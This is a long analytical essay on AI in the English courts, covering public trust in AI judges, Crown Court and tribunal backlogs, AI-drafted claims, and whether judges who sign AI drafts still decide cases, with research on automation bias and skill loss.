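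Actual appeals would be a better test, but the closest evidence is about what people say they would do. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI works made people trust unfavourable AI-assisted rulings more and feel less inclined to appeal. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding about clear decisions. But fewer appeals are welcome only if the rulings are right, and a fluent explanation could also discourage someone from challenging a wrong one.

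Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Sumption's. Onlookers tend to think a machine's ruling somewhat less fair than a human judge's, but people who lose do not reliably share that view. Nobody seems to have measured whether real litigants are less likely to obey a machine's ruling.

### Judges who use AI

Some American evidence suggests that Sumption's prediction also holds for human judges who use AI. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (2025), participants rated judges who relied only on their own expertise in bail and sentencing decisions as fairer and more legitimate than judges who relied on AI for some or all of the decision.

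This result is more relevant to English courts today than any experiment on robot judges. It suggests that judges who disclose using AI may lose some public confidence, though perhaps less for summaries like McNall's than for help with sentencing.

### What surveys ask, and about which cases

No British pollster seems to have asked people directly whether they would accept a court ruling from an AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the British evidence, warns more broadly that the use of AI in justice is growing faster than independent evidence about how it affects the people the system serves.

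The nearest British figures are about AI in general. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, only 18 per cent of UK adults trusted AI systems "to make decisions or take actions", and 72 per cent would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. These answers suggest that a government proposal for AI judges would start with little public support. But someone who wouldn't let an AI book a holiday might still let it decide a dispute over a £60 delivery, particularly if the alternative was a long wait.

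*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 42 per cent of Americans found automated risk assessment acceptable for people seeking parole and 56 per cent did not. It also describes a 2024 American study in which Kim and Peng found that people generally preferred human judges, but that ethnic and racial minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

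The explanation that minorities have less faith in human judges may be too simple, because Black participants in the 2025 research on bail and sentencing generally rated judges' legitimacy higher than white and Hispanic participants did.

The type of dispute also affects people's answers. In *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable an AI decision would be in 46 legal disputes. The answers fell into two groups. People strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships. They were more willing to accept AI for disputes about institutions and procedures, though even there they usually preferred a human. A second study, with 596 people, found the same division. People's expectations of AI were the strongest predictor of acceptance, accounting for about a quarter of the variation.

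Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable difference between the cases about the camera, bail and the prison sentence, although the stakes ran from $2,500 to ten extra years in prison. The two results can be reconciled, because John was always up against a company or the state, so Chen and colleagues never tested a dispute between people who know each other. Ella's parents might object to an AI judge more than John would, even though John faces prison, because their case is about how a family will live. If so, courts that reserved human judges for the highest-stakes cases would be choosing cases by a different standard from the public's.

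### eBay's 60 million disputes

Supporters of machine-made decisions can also cite Vos (2026), who said in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Sydney in August, that people "already happily accept some machine-made decisions". His example was eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours and, "we are told", resolves 90 per cent of them without human intervention.

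Vos gave no source for these figures. The first dates from at least February 2015, when the Civil Justice Council mentioned 60 million eBay disputes in a report on online dispute resolution, so it is a poor guide to eBay in 2026. Disputes resolved "without human intervention" can include ones that the buyer and seller settled themselves, without a ruling from a machine, for example when the buyer accepted half her money back. Under Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal until 2011, the software was first used to help the two sides reach agreement, through questions about what had gone wrong and suggested solutions.

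When eBay does impose a result, it is easier to accept than a court order. Buyers and sellers agree to eBay's rules when they join, and most of the sums are small. eBay can often move the money itself, so it doesn't depend on the loser's cooperation. A seller who feels cheated can still go to court. The homeowner with the leaking roof never agreed to let a machine decide, and he would have to find £20,000 or face bailiffs. His only remedy would be an appeal. We can infer even less from a refund for a faulty phone about how Ella's father would react to losing his weekends with her.

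Some evidence suggests that eBay's customers did not resent losing a dispute. Rule reported in 2012 that buyers who had been through one tended to use the site more afterwards, even if they had lost, unless the process took longer than about six weeks. This supports Vos's argument that people may choose a cheap answer in minutes over a judge's decision in months or years. He expects litigants to gain confidence once machines prove at least as reliable as judges, perhaps starting with calculations such as damages for an injury. Starting there is sensible because people can compare the machine's figures with judges' awards in similar cases, a check they don't have for a question such as whether Ella should go to New Zealand.

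### Are younger people less hostile?

Vos also thinks that people will accept machine judges more readily over time. In his April 2026 speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he told an audience of judges that young people do not respond "in a cautious and essentially hostile way" to the idea of a machine making judicial decisions more quickly and cheaply. He thought they had less patience with formality and cared more about solutions than about how they are reached. He cited a survey on how people get their news, but none on what young people think of machine judges.

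YouGov's survey partly supports Lord Sumption. Younger Britons were more open to AI than older ones, but every generation had concerns about how far to trust it. The survey was not about courts, so it cannot show whether younger people would accept losing a case to a machine.

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, did ask young people about courts, in an experiment with 793 Swiss university students. The students found AI judges in criminal courts more acceptable if the AI applied rules consistently, and if it could understand people's feelings. Those who most valued human contact and solidarity were particularly sceptical of an AI without empathy. These students evidently wanted more than a fast result. But Schenk did not compare them with older people, so Vos could still be right that they are less hostile than their parents.

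In Choi and Chao's two experiments, neither of which involved a court, losers rated the AI fairer than the manager. This was true of both the students, whose average age was 19, and the American adults, whose average age was 38. The students' preference was slightly stronger, but the comparison by age is rough because the two groups lived in different countries and read different stories, and the difference could easily be chance.

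Vos also assumes that today's young people will keep their attitudes as they age. But most 20-year-olds have never been through a divorce or a bankruptcy, and their views of judges may change if they do. The students in the 1990 experiment by Lind and his colleagues were about the same age as the people Vos has in mind, and they cared about having a say even when it could not change the result. This suggests that older people are not the only ones who care about fair process.

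In the same speech, Vos warned that machine-made decisions were likely to cause "high levels of dissatisfaction" unless courts introduced them carefully and with people's consent. He also said that people need much longer to accept a decision than a machine needs to make it, and would still need human help to accept it. Lord Briggs would let the public decide how far AI should go in the courts. To find out what the public wants, pollsters would have to ask about particular disputes and have people imagine losing them.

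## Will AI shorten the court queues?

Sumption forecast that AI's efficiency gains might disappoint ministers. Nobody can check this yet, because the Crown Court's AI assistants did not exist when he made the forecast. But court statistics show how large a gain the courts would need to shorten the queues, and trials of similar software in government offices give a rough idea of the likely gain.

### The Crown Court backlog

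The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) recorded 80,203 open cases in the Crown Court at the end of December 2025, more than twice as many as at the end of 2019. LBC reported that 21,002 of them had been open for at least a year, 27 per cent more than a year earlier, and that 2,600 trials would not start before 2028.

The Ministry of Justice revises its counts, and its *Courts data* (2026) now gives 80,462 cases for December 2025. The figure for 30 June 2026 is 80,829, a record but only 367 higher. Between those dates came the first quarterly fall since 2023, which barristers welcomed in the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), though it was only 37 cases. Old cases are still accumulating. By the end of March, 22,124 had been open for a year or more, according to the Law Gazette, and in October ministers put the share of cases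 that old at "almost a third" in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster as Justice Secretary sets out* (2026).

AI is unlikely to explain the slower growth in the backlog. Between April and June 2026 the Crown Court finished 27,837 cases, slightly fewer than its quarterly average for 2025. The backlog grew more slowly because fewer new cases arrived, 28,234 compared with an average of about 30,200. If the backlog falls in 2027, ministers may credit AI, but the number of cases finished per day a judge sits would be a better test of its effect.

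In 2025 the Crown Court received 120,693 cases and finished 114,490, so it needed to finish only about 5 per cent more to keep up. AI might plausibly help it do that, which is a reason to think Sumption is too gloomy about this court. Returning the backlog to its 2019 level would be much harder, because the court would have to clear some 42,000 cases on top of the new ones.

Ministers need efficiency more now that the Ministry of Justice has dropped most of its plan for trials without a jury. The ministry had projected that the backlog would reach 113,000 by 2029 even with record investment, and argued that only investment and reform together would reduce it. Alex Norris said that backlogs would still start falling in this Parliament, which must end by August 2029 (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*).

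### What the savings figures measure

The government argues that many small savings from AI will add up. Transcription saves people typing up notes, summaries shorten reading, and the listing tool fills courtrooms that would otherwise be empty. The ministry gave no price for the Crown Court assistants when it announced them in June 2026, and the savings it reports come mostly from the probation service.

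Ministers credited AI transcription with saving 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 probation meetings. That is about ten minutes a meeting, which is plausible given how long it takes to type up handwritten notes. How far to trust the figure depends on how the ministry measured it. Timing officers with and without the software would give much stronger evidence than asking them afterwards how much time they had saved.

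By June the ministry was forecasting a larger saving. It wrote in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that Justice Transcribe "could" free up the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year, but did not explain how it had reached that number. This might mean 450,000 hours if the ministry was counting 24-hour days, or about 140,000 if it was counting working days of about seven and a half hours.

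On either reading, the ministry wants probation officers to spend the time monitoring offenders, which is a good use but doesn't bring any trial forward. Courts might benefit indirectly, because probation officers also write the reports that judges read before sentencing, and a late report can delay a hearing. The ministry did not estimate that benefit.

The results of AI trials elsewhere in government depend heavily on how the benefits are measured. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, and in June 2025 it reported that they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot with 1,000 licences in autumn 2024. Its evaluators found that Copilot helped people summarise reports faster and better, but that users analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately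 than colleagues without it. Most users liked Copilot, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

Both departments evaluated their own projects, so neither study was independent. The software has improved a great deal since 2024, so a similar pilot today would probably find larger savings. But people's estimates of their own savings may be no more reliable than before. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

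Even if AI really saves a judge ten minutes, the queue gets shorter only if the judge uses them for the next case. The judge might reasonably write a more careful judgment or go home earlier instead. No one seems to have published a comparison of how many cases British courts finish with and without AI tools, which would settle Sumption's forecast.

### Why faster paperwork may not mean faster trials

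Suppose a case needs ten hours of a judge's time, two for reading and drafting and eight in court. If AI halves the reading and drafting, the case needs nine hours, or 10 per cent less. The judge can then finish ten cases in the time nine used to take. If AI did all the reading and drafting instantly, the case would still need eight hours, because witnesses would take just as long to give evidence.

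If the whole Crown Court achieved that 10 per cent saving and used all of it to hear more cases, it would finish about 127,000 a year, up from 114,490 in 2025. If new cases kept arriving at the 2025 rate, the backlog would return to its 2019 level in about six and a half years. Ministers would be right to want this, though it might not make a large difference to a victim waiting for a trial in 2028.

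The real gain would probably be smaller, because trials depend on more than judges' reading time. A judge who finishes her papers an hour early can't start another trial unless a courtroom is free and the jury, barristers, witnesses and defendant are all there. The defendant may still be on the way from prison. If the shortage is of barristers, saving the judge an hour adds no trials.

These arrangements often fail. Official figures show that 25 per cent of Crown Court trials between April and June 2026 were "ineffective", meaning that they did not go ahead on the day and needed a new date. The figure was 16 per cent in 2019, and at that rate about 700 fewer trials would have been ineffective in those three months of 2026. Another 31 per cent "cracked", meaning that the case ended without a trial, often because the defendant pleaded guilty at the last minute. The court had set aside time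 for both the ineffective and the cracked trials.

This makes the listing tool more promising than the assistants that made headlines in June. Software that detected three weeks ahead that a case still lacked an expert's report could give its slot to a case that was ready. It couldn't fix a shortage of barristers, but it could keep a jury from coming to court when no barrister was available.

Ministers evidently don't believe that paperwork is the only obstacle, since several of their other measures deal with the same problem without AI. New Law Journal reported plans to let prison vans use bus lanes, and a pilot in which traffic lights turn green as the vans approach. In October the Ministry of Justice announced £17.4 million for a pilot of first hearings by video link from police stations, so that nobody has to drive the defendant to court. It also promised up to £5 million for case coordinators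 in every Crown Court, who will look for problems before the trial date.

If AI reduced delays even modestly, that could also lead to further reductions. Leveson argues in *Overview from Sir Brian Leveson* that delay weakens the incentive to plead guilty early, since a guilty defendant can postpone punishment by waiting for trial. With a shorter wait, more defendants might plead guilty sooner and free up court time for others. Ministers are using "Blitz" courts, which hear similar cases together over a short period, partly to encourage earlier guilty pleas, Irish Legal News reported.

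Recent history gives reason not to expect too much, however. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, found that Crown Court productivity slumped after the pandemic but had recovered by the end of 2024, after adjusting for the growing complexity of cases. The backlog kept growing anyway, partly because of that complexity. Many cases now involve the contents of several mobile phones. AI is good at searching this material, as Sumption concedes for fraud trials, but it may also help each side find more in it to argue about.

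### Lord Briggs's "tsunami"

Police and prosecutors largely determine how many cases reach the Crown Court, but almost anyone can start a case in the civil courts and tribunals, and AI makes this much easier. Briggs told his Oxford audience that a person with no legal training can now describe a grievance to a chatbot in whatever order it comes to mind and get back a passable statement of claim. This takes seconds and costs little beyond the court fee. Court staff and judges need far longer just to read the claim and respond, let alone decide it. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from litigants in person.

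Briggs sees some good in this. In a 2016 review of the civil courts, he identified the cost of lawyers as the main obstacle to bringing modest claims, and AI removes much of that cost. If someone with a good £3,000 claim now sues when she would once have given up, the queue gets longer because the courts have become more accessible. But the benefit disappears if she then waits three years for a hearing.

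Lord Sumption sees no easy way to absorb the extra claims. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but it disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned. Taxpayers are likely to put the criminal backlog first. He rejects raising court fees because it would deter people from bringing claims, and cites the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Unison*, which struck down employment tribunal fees for that reason. AI can summarise files and help with research, but he thinks this will not raise productivity nearly enough while humans still run the process.

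Briggs and Sumption agree on that point, which is awkward for Sumption. If using AI to help human judges saves too little time, governments will face more pressure to let machines decide some cases.

The courts may also take a long time to adopt whatever tools they choose. In 2016, Briggs recommended a committee to write rules for online courts. Parliament did not legislate for one until 2022, and by May 2026 the committee had still not issued any final rules. Meanwhile, hastily drafted temporary rules for an electronic filing system stayed in force for almost ten years.

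### Are AI-drafted claims already arriving?

Employment tribunals are a good place to look for the surge, because claimants pay no fee and many have no lawyer. In the three months to June 2026 they received 14,000 claims from individuals, 28 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They finished 6,100, 6 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Open individual claims rose 51 per cent to a record 70,000.

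In *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026), employment lawyer Chloe Grant named AI tools as one cause of the rise, along with growing awareness of employment rights and easier access to legal information. She also said that tribunals routinely schedule final hearings two or even three years after a claim. Grant sees these cases at first hand, but the ministry does not record whether claimants used AI, so nobody can say how much of the rise is due to AI.

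The timing is at least consistent with her view. Workers normally have to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before making a claim. Individual cases there rose by 40 per cent between July 2023 and September 2025, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. Chatbots spread over the same period, but more redundancies or worse treatment at work could also have caused the increase.

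Future figures will be even harder to interpret because two legal changes should increase claims whether or not people use chatbots. Since 1 October 2026 workers have had six months to bring most claims, up from three, and from January 2027 they will need only six months' service to claim unfair dismissal.

In other tribunals, appeals about welfare benefits rose by 55 per cent in the year to the same quarter, while immigration and asylum appeals fell by 21 per cent. A chatbot can help to draft either kind, so the difference probably has more to do with how many people the government turns down. Claimants won 60 per cent of the benefit appeals that reached a hearing, the same as a year earlier. That rate may eventually show whether AI is bringing in good cases or weak ones, but the average case took 37 weeks to finish, so many of the recent appeals had not yet been heard.

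Claims are getting longer as well as more numerous, at least in the High Court. Sharp said in the lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary that every jurisdiction was seeing a boom in lengthy applications from litigants in person and some poorly qualified advisers. She said many were legally unsound, but a judge still has to read each one carefully. She did not give a number or blame AI for all of them. But if litigants use AI to turn two pages of complaint into thirty pages of argument, the extra reading will take up some of the time that judges might save by using AI themselves.

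The employment tribunals are in a much worse position than the Crown Court. They would have to finish 2.3 times as many individual claims as they do now to stop the queue of those claims from growing. In the ten-hour example, AI that did all the judge's reading and drafting would let them finish only 25 per cent more. Sumption's forecast looks likely to hold for the tribunals unless far more claims settle early.

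### AI and public investment

Sharp said the Crown Court's delays are so bad that "it would be irresponsible not to use AI" for jobs such as listing, transcription and translation. But she warned against presenting it as "a substitute for the public investment justice requires". Technology tempts governments because it seems to offer a way to finish more cases without paying for judges, courtrooms, staff and legal aid. She pointed out that in 2019–20 the ministry's funding for the courts service was 21 per cent lower in real terms than in 2010–11, and that lord chancellors swear an oath to provide the courts with adequate resources.

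However, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Productivity in the Crown Court* (2025) reports that recent increases in resources did not appear to have improved performance. A new courtroom is little use if a quarter of its trials fall through, and better organisation, with or without AI, may do more good than another building.

The employment tribunals support Sharp's argument more strongly. They finished 65,018 individual claims in 2009–10 and 26,377 in 2025–26, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). Cases may have become harder since then, and the number of claims fell steeply after ministers introduced fees in 2013. Still, the tribunals once finished more than twice as many claims a year as they do now without any AI, a far larger difference than savings on paperwork are likely to make.

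Whether AI becomes a substitute for investment will depend on what ministers do with the time it saves. If AI cuts the judge's time on each case by 10 per cent and the Treasury then pays for 10 per cent fewer sitting days, the courts will finish the same number of cases as before and people will wait just as long.

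## If a judge approves an AI's draft, who has decided?

Lord Sumption accepts some help from AI but wants humans to do the judging. A lot of work falls between the two, and AI saves more of the time ministers want to save as it does more of this work. The builder's claim against the homeowner with the leaking roof shows how the work can pass from judge to AI without anyone deciding that it should.

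Suppose £6,000 of the £20,000 bill is for extra timber. Before fitting it, the builder texted the homeowner, "Don't worry about the extra, we'll sort it." He may have meant that he wouldn't charge for the timber, or only that they could talk about the price later.

### Six steps from an index to a signature

The AI first indexes the papers and puts the text in a folder called "Messages, June". The judge has lost nothing so far. Next it summarises the papers, writing that the builder "said the extra cost would be settled later". That fairly reports one meaning of the text but omits the other. The AI then lists the issues as whether the roof leaks and what a repair would cost. It leaves out whether the builder gave the timber away, because nothing in the summary suggests that he did. It proposes that the homeowner pay £17,000, after a deduction of £3,000 for the leak, and drafts a clear, polite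 judgment. The judge reads the draft, corrects a date and signs.

If the builder did give the timber away, the homeowner has lost £6,000 on a point that no human considered, even though nobody replaced the judge and every sentence in the draft may be true.

Judges disagree about the point in this sequence at which the decision stops being the judge's own. On the approach Judge McNall took in his tax case, a judge who signs the draft has made the decision, provided that the judge really weighed the arguments. Briggs doubts that litigants are getting the human decision they expect if the judge only approves the AI's plan of action and reviews its draft. Under the judiciary's position statement of October 2026, the AI's proposed outcome would be objectionable if it displaced the judge's own reasoning.

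Sharp's concern begins at an even earlier stage. In her June 2026 lecture, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, she distinguished assistance from influence and warned that AI may produce "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". The summary of the builder's text narrows the analysis in this way, two steps before anyone mentions an outcome. Sumption's own reasons should lead him to agree with her, because if a judge's impression of people matters, it also matters who or what described them to the judge.

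Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult problem in this area. AI will soon give judges "assistance" much faster than they can check it, so a process that looks like assistance on paper may not be assistance in practice.

Whether the judge has decided the case seems to depend more on what she knows when the draft arrives than on how many steps the AI has taken. If she has read the messages and worked out what the builder meant, she has decided the case, even if AI then writes every word of the judgment. If she knows the case only from the summary, she has largely accepted a machine's account of it, and typing the judgment herself doesn't change that.

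The later steps already exist outside the courts. Vos described an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for low-value construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews.

### Why a draft is hard to resist

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is reason to doubt it, affects experienced professionals. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, showing them each scan with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists assessed about 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced assessed only 20 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

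Anchoring is the tendency for the first number or conclusion someone sees to pull their own answer towards it. It is slightly different because it does not require trust in the source. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a 2001 study by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, in which 167 American magistrate judges had to set damages for a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a hopeless argument that his claim was worth less than $75,000. They rejected it, but then awarded him $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who never heard the argument.

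German researchers led by Birte Englich found in 2006 that even a roll of the dice could pull lawyers' sentences for a shoplifter towards the number rolled, and that a high number brought more incriminating arguments to mind. This suggests that a draft judgment may be a stronger anchor than a bare figure, because it also supplies the arguments. A judge who has just read five good reasons for awarding £17,000 has to find the reasons against it unaided.

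A summary can also sway the judge by what it leaves out. The official rule that judges must read the underlying documents only partly solves this, because a judge who reads the summary first will probably accept its interpretation of the builder's text.

A busy judge also has a practical reason to agree with the draft. Signing it takes a minute, while rejecting its finding on the timber means rewriting the reasons, the sum and perhaps the order for costs. She could remove that incentive by telling the AI to write the opposite judgment, which would take seconds. But if the AI can so easily write a judgment for either side, the quality of the draft's reasoning proves little about who should win.

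### Judges who received risk scores

Experiments on real judges have mostly tested aids simpler than a draft, such as the Public Safety Assessment. American courts use this score when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. It combines the person's age with eight facts about their criminal record, estimates the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends either release or cash bail.

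Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported the first randomised trial of algorithm-assisted decisions in real courts in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases as they came in, and the judge saw the algorithm's score only for even-numbered cases. The score had little overall effect in the 1,891 cases they analysed. The judge released 705 people without cash bail in the 943 cases without the score, and 705 in the 948 cases with it.

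These totals don't show a small effect of the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendations in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen the score and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. So the score seems to have changed which people had to pay bail, but not how many. It did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge was right not to defer to it, because following it in every case would probably have been worse. It recommended bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

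A second trial, in Utah, is closer to approving a file, because the judges decided on paper without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases. Among people whose scores favoured release, judges who did not see the score set cash bail for about 80 per cent, and judges who saw it did so for about 72 per cent. The score influenced the judges somewhat, but they did not simply follow it.

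*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of such research, concludes that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, judges' use of one sentencing tool declined over time. These findings are the best evidence against the fear that judges will do whatever a machine recommends. However, overriding a machine is not always wise. In another study, some judges who overrode a risk score did better than the score by considering aggravating circumstances, while others jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

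Judges can also resist a risk score more easily than a draft. A score gives the judge a number and a recommendation, without an account of the case or reasons ready to sign. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out research on AI that generates documents, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover AI drafts.

### Law students and judges with AI-written text

A court gives a default judgment to the claimant when the defendant never replies. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year in debt cases alone, and its staff spend about four minutes checking each one. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. The files averaged about 55 pages. Four per cent of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, and in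 another tenth the award should have been smaller. Hurried approval therefore produces unjust results even without AI.

The researchers then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and writes an explanation with quotations from the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 per cent less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on points that unaided students got right. They caught 82 per cent of defects serious enough to defeat the claim, compared with 73 per cent without the AI, but only 11 reviews involved such a defect, so the difference amounts to one case.

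These results support Sumption's view that AI can help people work through documents. But the students were checking whether a document contained a date or a signature, which takes little discretion. The study does not show that they could have corrected an AI that misread the builder's text.

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Most received JudgeGPT, a language model linked to Pakistani cases and statutes, and training in its use. A second group received the tool with only a general course on technology and law, and a third received the general course alone. Judges used the tool mainly for legal research and help with writing. Courts finished about 6.3 per cent more cases a year in a district with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and training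 in its use. Appeals fell slightly.

Judges with the tool also submitted opinions with more text that detection software classified as AI-written. A language model rated the quality of their opinions slightly higher, and two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its comparisons about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants courts to work faster, but they don't show who decided the cases. Losing parties may appeal less because the rulings are better, or because a fluent ruling looks harder to challenge.

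A judge may not know that AI wrote the draft. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that several American federal judges were unsure how their staff used AI. Two judges admitted in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that turned out to contain errors, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

American judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted, so a defender of AI drafts can ask what has changed. One difference is that a judge can ask the clerk why the draft ignores the builder's text, whereas if she asks an AI, the explanation it produces afterwards is not necessarily the reason for its original output, as Sharp pointed out. The comparison is still fair, because a judge who signs a clerk's draft without knowing the case has not really decided it either.

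### A thousand decisions

Vos imagines a judge presented with 1,000 machine decisions and thinks that economic and time pressures "will inevitably lead to judicial approval". He gives no figures for these pressures, but simple arithmetic shows how strong they could be.

A judge who spends 30 minutes checking each of 1,000 decisions needs 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work. This example assumes that the AI decides 5 per cent of the cases wrongly, which makes 50 errors, that a 30-minute check catches four in five of them, and that a shorter check catches proportionally fewer. None of these assumptions comes from a real court.

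| Minutes per decision | Hours for 1,000 | Errors the judge catches | Wrong decisions the judge signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 40 | 10 |
| 15 | 250 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 67 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 49 |

The four-minute row uses the time that staff in Los Angeles have for a default judgment. At that speed the judge signs all 1,000 decisions with 45 of them wrong, hardly fewer than if nobody had checked. The third assumption may understate how many errors a short check catches, because people often find the obvious mistakes first. If each minute instead catches the same fraction of the remaining errors, a 15-minute check leaves about 22 wrong decisions and a four-minute check about 40.

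But a full check could be worthwhile. If each of these cases would take a judge three hours to decide from scratch, checking the drafts in 1,000 cases would save 2,500 hours and leave ten errors. Unaided judges might well make more. The weakness in Vos's example is the word "inevitably", since a court could limit how many drafts a judge may approve in a day.

Keeping to that limit would get harder as the AI improved. If it decided only 1 per cent of cases wrongly, a judge checking thoroughly would find a mistake about once every 62 hours. People are bad at spotting things they rarely find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched pictures of cluttered bags for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

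An AI with a 1 per cent error rate would make ten mistakes in 1,000 cases without a judge, the same number as the worse AI makes after 500 hours of careful checking. Ministers would then question the need for those 500 hours. Sumption could answer that people are entitled to a human decision however accurate the machine is, but that would require the judge to do more than look for mistakes.

### Drift, and systems that courts cannot inspect

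Vos describes pressure on one judge with a pile of drafts, while Sharp is more concerned about a whole court system. She fears "a gradual drift" in which standardised prompts lead to standardised summaries, then standardised risk scores and eventually standardised outcomes. This could happen without anyone ever proposing to replace judges. Courts could come to depend on a few systems that outside companies control and update invisibly. Judges would still be formally independent, but their information would reach them through technology that the courts could not "inspect, challenge or control".

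For example, an update that shortened every summary by a fifth might overnight drop messages like the builder's from summaries of building disputes across the country. No judge would have chosen this, and each might notice nothing wrong. A clerk who writes poor summaries, by contrast, harms only one judge's cases.

Who buys the system matters too. Sharp says that a model procured by the executive may reflect the executive's priorities "without impropriety", and that one designed for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing. This is awkward in the tribunals, where the government is often a party and the Ministry of Justice helps to provide the tools.

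The declining influence of Virginia's sentencing tool suggests that judges don't inevitably drift into deferring to such tools. But those judges could ignore it, which is much harder when every document reaches a judge through the tool. China may be closer to that situation. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes a language model in Shenzhen's courts that covers 85 steps in almost all civil and commercial cases, and notes concerns about over-reliance.

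Courts can limit this dependence without seeing inside the model. They could keep a few hundred old cases with known difficulties, such as an ambiguous text message, and test the system on them after every update. The judiciary's new steering group already has to assess each new product or use, and it would need to treat a major update as a new product. These tests would catch the faults that someone thought to include, but they would not restore a court's ability to work without the system, and Sharp fears the loss of that ability most.

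### Can a reviewer remain a judge?

Briggs asks how judges would develop or even maintain their skills if they mostly reviewed drafts. Unlike automation bias, this problem might not appear for years, because the first judges to review AI drafts will have spent decades writing their own.

Evidence from medicine suggests that people may lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the decline, and finding a growth on a screen is unlike weighing evidence. Still, the decline was quick and affected people who had learned the skill properly.

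Some American judges share the concern. In a survey of 112 federal judges, many who thought AI could save time were also uneasy about "skill atrophy", according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, told a conference in November 2026 that lawyers learn by doing apparently mundane work (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*). They read 50 cases and gradually see which ones matter, or draft a note and have someone senior criticise it. If machines do this work, and judges also stop researching and writing, he expects that their "critical faculties will atrophy". Courts would then insist on a human check while removing the training people need to do it.

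His paradoxical answer is to train some lawyers without AI so that they can supervise it. Parts of legal education would require people to research, draft and reason for themselves, and the same might apply to judges. He expects there to be fewer lawyers overall, but says the "expert cadre" will need more investment than lawyers get now.

This is probably right about training, since the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were the best at resisting wrong advice. It is less convincing as a complete solution. The Polish doctors had trained without AI and apparently still lost some of their skill, so judges would need to keep deciding some cases unaided throughout their careers. A smaller group of experts would also have more drafts each to check, which brings back the problem of the 1,000 decisions. And law firms have little reason to pay for years of slow training if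 the lawyer can then leave for a competitor.

### Checking for nuance, context and moral sensitivity

Sumption's remedy is that judges who use AI must check its output for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity". A judge can do part of this by reading only the draft. She can see that it calls the homeowner "evasive" without explanation, or mentions a family's ruined bedroom only as an item in a repair estimate. She can soften the wording and ask for better reasons.

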